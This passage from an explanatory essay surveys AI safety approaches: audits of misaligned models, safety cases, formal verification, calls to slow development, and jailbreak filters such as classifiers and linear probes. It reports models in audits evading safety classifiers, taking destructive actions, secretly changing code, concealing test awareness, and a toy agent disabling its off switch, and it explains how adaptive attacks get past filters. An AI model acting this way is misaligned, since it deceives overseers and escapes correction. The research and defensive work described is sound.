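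As with DeepMind's layers of monitoring, how well this works depends almost entirely on how often the checks fail together, which nobody seems to know. Hobbhahn called for experiments to find out, such as testing whether monitors that read a model's text miss the same cases as linear probes. One way to measure the overlap would be to train a model against one check and see how much worse the others become at catching its misalignment. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, would be a natural place to do this.

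### What audits found in 2025 and 2026

The first major trial was an audit in which Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a misaligned model and compared techniques for diagnosing it. Bowman reports that several independent methods revealed important facts about the model that ordinary behavioural testing didn't readily show. He adds that the circumstances were relatively favourable.

Audits of Anthropic's own models were mostly reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) described that model as the company's most aligned so far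 on an automated behavioural audit. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own, and found no sign that it was evading oversight or deliberately underperforming.

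Audits of other models found more worrying behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Analysis of its internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This supports Bowman's case for using several kinds of check, because a tester who saw only the action could have taken it for a mistake. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four other failures by leading models in simulated high-stakes work, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud.

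These results are weak evidence about *s* for a model that is trying to hide. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 often recognised when it was in a test, and didn't always say so in its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes an earlier Anthropic finding that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. A model that recognises tests could pass many behavioural checks for that same reason, which would make the checks' failures correlated. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* identifies another possible source of correlation. The AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

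Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that this argument relies on the claim that current models probably can't undermine oversight without leaving evidence, which in the formula means that *s* is low. Anthropic also thinks it unlikely that training has fitted its models to the alignment assessment, but it says it could be wrong if, for example, the models have stronger hidden capabilities or more awareness of testing than it believes.

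In July, Anthropic considered the overall risk from misalignment "very low". In September, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) raised the rating to "low". In between, on July 30, the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added four kinds of less severe misbehaviour, some of it on real government websites, with minimal real-world impact. Trial and error is much less attractive if the trials themselves can do harm, so a developer auditing a capable agent needs working containment before the first test, as well as monitoring after release.

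### Where the method stops working

Bowman intends his strategy for early AGI systems, with abilities around those of human experts, and expects it to begin failing beyond that. Existing training methods will probably be less able to align systems that reason much better than people, so the loop may never produce a model that passes. Systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also get past the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of. Passing would then be weaker evidence of alignment, and both *q* and *s* would rise.

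By Anthropic's account, its models haven't reached that point. In September 2026, it described Claude Opus 5.5 as still far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers. Bowman expects developers to recognise the ceiling from capability tests, red-teaming and warning signs in earlier models, though he says estimating when they have reached it is "not trivial". Beyond the ceiling he relies on bootstrapping, as DeepMind would if progress sped up. A misaligned system that had passed the checks would then be helping to align its successors.

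## The case for slower research, and for delaying AI to finish it

Bowman expects his loop to fail on systems that reason much better than the people testing them. For such systems, DeepMind would need amplified oversight, which doesn't work yet. Some researchers conclude that developers need a form of assurance that doesn't depend on outwitting the system, even if it takes many years to build. Others want companies to slow AI development until that work is done. The first view doesn't require the second, but anyone who thinks that only slow research will be good enough, and that dangerous AI will arrive before it is finished, has a reason to want a delay.

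### What testing cannot establish

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can find failures but can't show that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

Testing does support some estimates of failure rates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is modest evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. For 95% confidence, the developer needs about three million miles without a failure. To claim fewer than one failure per billion uses with the same confidence, the developer needs about three billion uses without a failure, which might be possible for short chat replies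 but not for tasks that take an AI agent several days.

These figures are also valid only if later use resembles the tests. Other drivers, for example, may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars. That condition fails completely for a misaligned system that recognises when it is being tested, since it can behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

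Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once civil engineers had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison probably overstates the role of theory a little, since engineers also had many collapsed bridges to learn from, and nobody can learn from severe AI harm in that way.

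### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. They build the guarantee from a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system or its outputs against the specification. They grade possible versions of each component by how much safety each would give if it worked.

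| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Formal rules covering a comprehensive safety property |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proof that the chance of failure is below a stated bound |

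A toy example shows how the parts fit together. An AI system decides each hour how much water to pump into a town's tank. The specification is that no hourly reading may exceed 10 metres. The world model is that the town draws off at least 0.5 metres every hour, as long as there is that much in the tank, and that water enters only through the pump. If the level is *h* and the system proposes to add *u* metres, the verifier approves only when:

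*h* + *u* − 0.5 ≤ 10

With the level at 9.2 metres, the verifier approves adding 1 metre, because the next reading will be 9.7 at most. If the reading is 9.7 and the system proposes another metre, the verifier rejects it, because the level could reach 10.2. Whenever the verifier rejects a proposal, the pump stays off, which never raises the level. A tank that starts below the limit will therefore always stay within it, provided the world model is right.

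The proof doesn't depend on what is inside the AI system, so the guarantee would be the same for a huge neural network that nobody understands or a system that is trying to flood the town. This is the main attraction of the approach for systems more capable than their testers.

The guarantee is only as good as the other two components, though. An empty tank satisfies the specification, so the system could leave the town without water. And the world model fails if the outlet is blocked. Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple way to carry that doubt into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least:

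(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is 0.0001 per hour, the guarantee is 99.8% over a day but only 42% over a year. A 99.9% guarantee over a year would require ε to be below about one in nine million per hour. This is a good reason to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again, as they suggest. They also want monitors that look for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if it is.

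The formula assumes that errors in the model occur at random, with a known limit on how often. A capable system searching for ways to achieve its goal could find these errors deliberately, because the verifier will approve actions that the model wrongly counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm well can stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

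They don't ask developers to wait for all this. They call for an "anytime" portfolio of research, from cheap tests to formal guarantees, so that society has the best available techniques at every stage. They also expect useful partial results, such as remote off switches and chips proven to work only in certain places.

Although the research is slow, a finished verifier might eventually be quicker to put in place than some of DeepMind's measures. A developer has to repeat its tests for every new model, but it could reuse a good specification and verification method with much less work. A verifier that checks only outputs would also still work after a change in network design that forced engineers to rebuild their linear probes.

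### Theory before engineering

Agent foundations researchers study more basic questions, such as what it means for a system to have goals, to reason about a world that contains it, and to trust a more capable successor. Much of the field grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The field's advocates think people are unlikely to build a safe goal-directed system by trial and error if they can't say what one would be even with unlimited computing power.

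The off switch is a good example of the problems this research addresses. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if people shut it down first, which they will do with probability 0.3. The system can disable the switch, but it loses 1 point for doing so.

leaving the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 = 7

disabling it: 10 − 1 = 9

A system that maximises its expected score disables the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The obvious fix is to also award 10 points for being shut down. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 points and disabling it 9. But this works only if the two rewards stay well matched. If finishing the task is actually worth 15 points, disabling the switch again scores higher, at 14 points compared with 13.5. If it is worth only 6, the system scores higher by getting itself shut down, perhaps by alarming its operators.

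In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined a correction to an AI system's goals that automatically makes the system value being shut down and continuing to run equally. They found that such a system has no reason to keep its shutdown switch working, or to build one into any new system it creates, and they left the problem open. A developer could test a model for years and see it accept shutdown every time without learning whether its goals have this flaw.

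It's harder to say how developers should use the answer. Nobody writes down a score for today's models, and training shapes their goals only indirectly. Developers could learn from a theorem which goals are safe, but they would still need a way to instil those goals and check that they had succeeded. Agent foundations is therefore further from use than formal verification, which can at least guard a model's outputs when its goals are unknown.

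### Will it be ready?

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes the basic criticism of formal verification in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. For the harms people fear most, such as the effect of a new molecule on the human body, nobody has an adequate model or could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. A guarantee about a physical machine also requires someone to keep checking that the machine still matches its description.

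Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that formal proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and that "harm" is too vague to formalise easily. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what each person will do. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

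The boldest reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be right, but knowing that such models are possible doesn't help much with having them ready when they're needed.

The system needs an accurate model only of the plan it carries out, while the verifier needs a model that is accurate for every action it might approve. The system's model may also be encoded in its weights in a form no auditor can read.

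Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI to try to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since moved away from its original plans for the programme's second technical area, which was to cover machine learning, and expanded the first, which develops mathematical tools. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI, and now aims to show the tools' value in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

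The new focus makes sense because specifications are easiest to write for software. For example, an engineer who translates an old program into a safer language can require the new program to behave exactly like the old one. But the new focus also moves the research programme away from how to guarantee the safety of a general-purpose AI system.

Proofs are getting easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems with limited abilities would take over most of the specialised labour of proving theorems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People don't need to trust the model that found such a proof, because the checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people.

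This weakens the claim that formal verification can't be ready in time, but only for one of the three components. In mathematics, the theorem is the specification, and there is no outside world to model. A better prover could immediately prove that the water tank never overflows, even if the specification omits the town's need for drinking water or the model omits the chance that the outlet blocks. AI may also help with specifications and models, for example by proposing specifications and looking for cases where two of them conflict. People would then have to judge whether the result captures what they meant, which is the same oversight problem that DeepMind hasn't solved.

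### Safety cases as a middle way

A developer can adopt some of this discipline without proving anything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models and argues that their developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

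Suppose a developer wants to let a model write code on its internal systems for three months. Its main claim might be that the model is very unlikely to sabotage them. It could support this with two narrower claims, that monitors would catch an attempt and that staff could undo the damage in time. For each claim, it would list its evidence, such as how often the monitors caught testers imitating a saboteur, and its assumptions, such as that the model is no better at hiding than the testers were. Critics could then challenge that assumption directly.

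Writing the argument out also shows how uncertainty accumulates. If the conclusion depends on five independent steps and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure that all five hold.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: it couldn't cause a catastrophe if it tried, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is the quickest to make, because capability tests may be enough, but it stops being true as models improve. Slower research would help most with the third, that the system is trustworthy.

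A safety case can include a formal proof where one exists and test results elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept a safety case based on either or both, provided it yields a quantitative guarantee. Most developers can't yet offer numbers they would defend, so in practice their safety cases may be careful accounts of how much they don't know.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He would rather have companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve products. He suggests that critics focus less on lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This reasoning is close to the case for quick measures. It also applies to safety cases, as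 long as everyone treats the first version as a draft rather than as permission to proceed.

OpenAI has moved towards requiring safety cases earlier. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which extends them from deployment to training. A safety case written just before release comes too late if a model can do harm during training.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared industry standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity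 is easy to track during pretraining, but two models with the same score can have very different abilities after post-training, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use would matter a lot.

### Changing the date

DeepMind's argument for quick measures treats the arrival date of AGI as something to prepare for. People who want to slow AI are trying to make short timelines less likely. In the earlier invented example, with a 60% chance of short timelines, the slow project prevents 36% of the expected harm, slightly less than the quick measure's 40%. If governments or companies could halve that chance to 30%, the slow project would prevent 63%.

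Calls to slow AI development grew louder in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the three steps he proposed: companies would accept outside evaluators on their premises, industry and democratic governments would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

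*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this up on November 30 with proposals for a law. It would let a regulator block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic itself will start with 14 days.

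If each model must wait before it can help build the next, only so many generations can follow one another in a year, however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. This limit directly addresses Filan's worry about research effort that doubles every day and a half.

These waits are short, though, compared with the illustrative lead times given earlier. Anthropic's is long enough for one round of fine-tuning, and even 90 days is too short to replace a pretrained model. Such waits mostly give time for quick measures. Foundational research would benefit mainly from the exemption for safety work, because the new model could spend up to three months on safety before anyone used it to advance capabilities. That would help only if people could trust the model's research.

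A delay long enough for foundational work would have to last years, and MIRI wants a halt of this kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. They reject trial and error because developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and the first failure with a stronger system would leave nobody to try again. After years of work on agent foundations, MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI, one of the field's founding institutions, thus agrees with DeepMind that foundational work won't be ready on the current schedule, and it wants AI delayed for that reason.

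In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to enforce a pause in training new frontier models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe a pause of perhaps ten years in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. A few companies dominate the supply chain, which makes this more practical than policing every laboratory. Ending production wouldn't disable the training chips already in data centres, so somebody would have to monitor or retire those.

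Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify hardware such as chips with a proven time limit or remote off switch. Countries that don't trust each other could check that the chips comply with an agreement to delay AI, as they check each other's nuclear activities. This part of the slow research might be ready early enough to help delay AI until the rest is finished.

### Rivals, and the pledge that Anthropic dropped

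Some people doubt that the danger justifies a delay. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies. If the change does take decades, slower research will have time to mature without a delay. One sign that something unusual is happening, though, is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it thanks to AI. That is far from a runaway process, but it leaves safety researchers less time.

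The more common objection is that a careful developer would lose to a careless one. Amodei uses it against a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

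ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, contrary to the usual assumption that China would keep its pace and overtake. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

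How much these measures slow a developer depends on how strict they are. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, a developer that gave up half its computing power would lose about six months, or less if better algorithms were also driving its progress. Six months is nearly all of the present lead over Chinese companies, but less than half of the lead ChinaTalk expects if those companies had to work alone.

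A company that delayed releasing finished models would lose even less ground to Chinese companies, because they would also have to wait to learn from those models. But the delay wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so researchers worried about a misaligned model in internal use would get no extra time.

Competition between American companies has already led one of them to abandon a safety pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three developers it compared had pledged to halt development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient to manage the risks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause in that situation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant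 lead over a competitor.

A company that stops while its rivals continue may achieve little, as Shah and colleagues also warn. But under the new condition, Anthropic is least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is also when everyone has the least time for safety work. A developer that counts on stopping as its last quick measure has to consider whether it would actually stop then.

Anthropic has since slowed down without a pledge. In November it announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is limited, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller internal research continues, and the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new frontier models the same month.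 Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and says that only a law can bind everyone.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can, or how the company would find out if it was wrong.

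## How quickly filters around a model can be updated, and how well they hold

A developer could replace a filter many times during the 14 to 90 days for which Amodei would keep a new model from helping to build the next one. In the invented hospital incident, engineers had a retrained classifier running a day and a half after they decided on it. But this speed is useful only if the new classifier stops most of what the old one missed and still lets through similar questions that nurses and security engineers ask for good reasons.

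### From one observed attack to a retrained filter

Researchers working on jailbreaks had mostly looked for a fixed defence that nobody could break. The results were discouraging, and attackers publicly broke some of the best defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each family soon after it first appears. Its method has five steps.

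1. The developer runs its model behind an input classifier, which reads each request before the model answers it.
2. A jailbreak gets through, and a later review of the model's answer reveals it.
3. A second language model writes up to 1,000 variants of the jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests.
4. Engineers fine-tune the classifier on the observed attacks and the variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests.
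5. They adjust the score at which the classifier blocks, so that the system refuses the same share of requests as before.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to reset the blocking threshold after retraining a classifier. Suppose the old classifier blocked every request that scored above 0.5, including 2% of harmless ones. After retraining, 4% of harmless requests score above 0.5, but only 2% score above 0.7. If the engineers leave the threshold at 0.5, the new classifier will catch more attacks partly because it blocks more requests overall. If they raise it to 0.7, any increase in attacks caught comes from better distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

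Peng and colleagues tested a retrained filter against six kinds of jailbreak on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open ones. The filter was a classifier with eight billion weights. Retraining it using one example of each kind of jailbreak cut the attackers' success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6% on altered versions that imitated an attacker adapting a known jailbreak.

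Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the engineers trained the filter only on copies of the observed examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both tests. When they trained it with 1,000 variants of each example, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Another method, which needs no training, had a language model write text-matching rules. It also reduced the success rate more than fifteenfold on the kinds of attack already observed, but it did much worse on altered attacks.

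Peng and colleagues measured how many examples the filter needed, but not how long the update took. Training is a small job, one pass over 10,000 to 12,000 examples, so checking and rolling out the new filter would probably take most of the time. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the updated filter works, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data, and nobody tried to defeat the updated filter specifically. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew the technique might be able to design attacks that evade it.

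A persistent attacker can also still get through after a 93.6% cut. If an altered jailbreak worked one time in five before the update, it works about 1.3% of the time afterward, and 100 independent attempts have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 12%. The update therefore protects much better when the developer also suspends accounts.

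### What it costs to screen every conversation

A filter also inconveniences users and costs money for as long as it runs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic design that starts with a "constitution", which lists in plain language what the filter should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for both lists, and other software paraphrases and translates them.

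Engineers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, staff edit the list and generate new training data, without having to collect real examples by hand.

The two best-known results come from different versions of the system. The first version was a prototype, which 405 people were invited to attack for prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 of them actively looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of their 113 reports had answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which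 made it useless as a product.

The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed subjects, and it covered only chemical weapons. It raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, a rough figure based on 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the prize-seekers never attacked it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

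One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let the serving system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A developer replacing a filter in a hurry therefore has to test the software around the classifier as well as the classifier itself.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that got past this design. Such attacks tend to make the guarded model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

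An "exchange classifier", which judges each part of an answer together with the question, replaced the input classifier. Two further changes then reduced the computation the system needed. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
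|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a linear probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% reported a year earlier. For a service with 100 million exchanges a day, that would be a drop from 380,000 refusals to 50,000. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, or 73,000 a day, so the new techniques account for only a small part of that drop. The final version refuses slightly more than the two before it, and its main advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

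The one high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence that this system is harder to break than the first. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together give better evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the test questions and prizes changed between tests.

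No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the prize programme hadn't found one against the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's result comes from the same kind of programme, so it is weak evidence that this version would withstand the best-equipped attackers.

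### Two stages and a linear probe

In the two-stage version, a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Because the first stage only escalates, it can afford many false alarms. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the cost of running each stage on one exchange, and *r* the share that the first stage escalates. Then:

average cost = *c*₁ + *r* · *c*₂

The first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less traffic would save little. To save more, the developer needs a first stage that uses much less compute, such as a linear probe.

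As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here ψ is the list of activations, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training finds the *W* and *b* that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The guarded model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

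A probe that scored each token separately would raise too many false alarms, so Cunningham and colleagues train it on the average of *z* over 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens have a *z* of −4 and one has +8. The +8 token alone would give a probability of 0.9997 and stop the answer. The average is −3.25, which gives a probability of 0.04, so the answer continues.

In the final version, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier. With *c*₁ close to zero, the average compute is 0.055 instead of 0.43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. If their first system added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the earlier one did, the final version adds less than 1%.

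The system combines the raw scores from both stages, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a small classifier were less closely correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. The probe and the small classifier together also outperformed the two language-model classifiers, which need more compute. This begins to fill a gap in the evidence on combining monitors that Shah and colleagues had pointed out. However, the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

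The weights in *W* fit only one model's activations, so a developer would also need a probe ready for every model it might suddenly have to switch customers to.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that differs slightly from Anthropic's. It uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

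Their main difficulty was that a probe can work well in testing and fail on real traffic. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A plain linear probe then missed 99% of the attacks in very long inputs, a failure that tests on short inputs would not have revealed. The probe they selected had a more elaborate design and missed 3% of them, though it was trained on the same short inputs.

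Attackers who adapt are harder to stop. When a language model rewrote the attacks to get past safeguards, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

This result is much less encouraging than Anthropic's, probably in part because requests for help with an attack look very much like the ordinary security work that many customers do every day. Kramár and colleagues also set their thresholds to limit false alarms for those customers, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. In an emergency, a developer could lower the threshold within minutes to catch more attacks, but this would also block more legitimate security work, possibly just when defenders needed the model most.

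### Filters that read a written policy

A company can change a classifier's rules without retraining it if the classifier is a general language model that reads the rules along with each conversation. OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind in October 2025 (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A company supplies its own written policy, and the model reasons about whether a conversation breaks it. Staff can block something new by editing the policy, which takes no longer than writing a few paragraphs, though they still have to test the change.

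OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better, and that reasoning about every item takes time and computing power. This agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found earlier that year when they compared their trained classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that worked from instructions, with or without examples. All three versions cost more to run, refused more ordinary conversations and stopped fewer jailbreaks than the trained classifiers.

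Rewording a classifier's instructions doesn't always help. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions for their language-model classifier and saw no significant improvement. Editing the policy works well when a rule is wrong or missing, but it may do little when the model misapplies a sound rule.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model applies the written policy to a set of examples, and engineers use its verdicts to train small probes that read the internals of an existing classifier. The probes estimate when the classifier's verdict conflicts with the policy, and the system reverses those verdicts. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had passed. The share of safe items blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose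 by up to 7 percentage points in the other three.

Another experiment tested what happens when a company adds a rule, in this case one that prohibits a model from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that had not been trained on this rule caught violations of it at a rate about 12 points lower than for familiar rules. With the probes, the gap shrank to within 1.8 points. This method is slower than editing a policy because it requires labelled examples, but the classifier still takes little compute to run.

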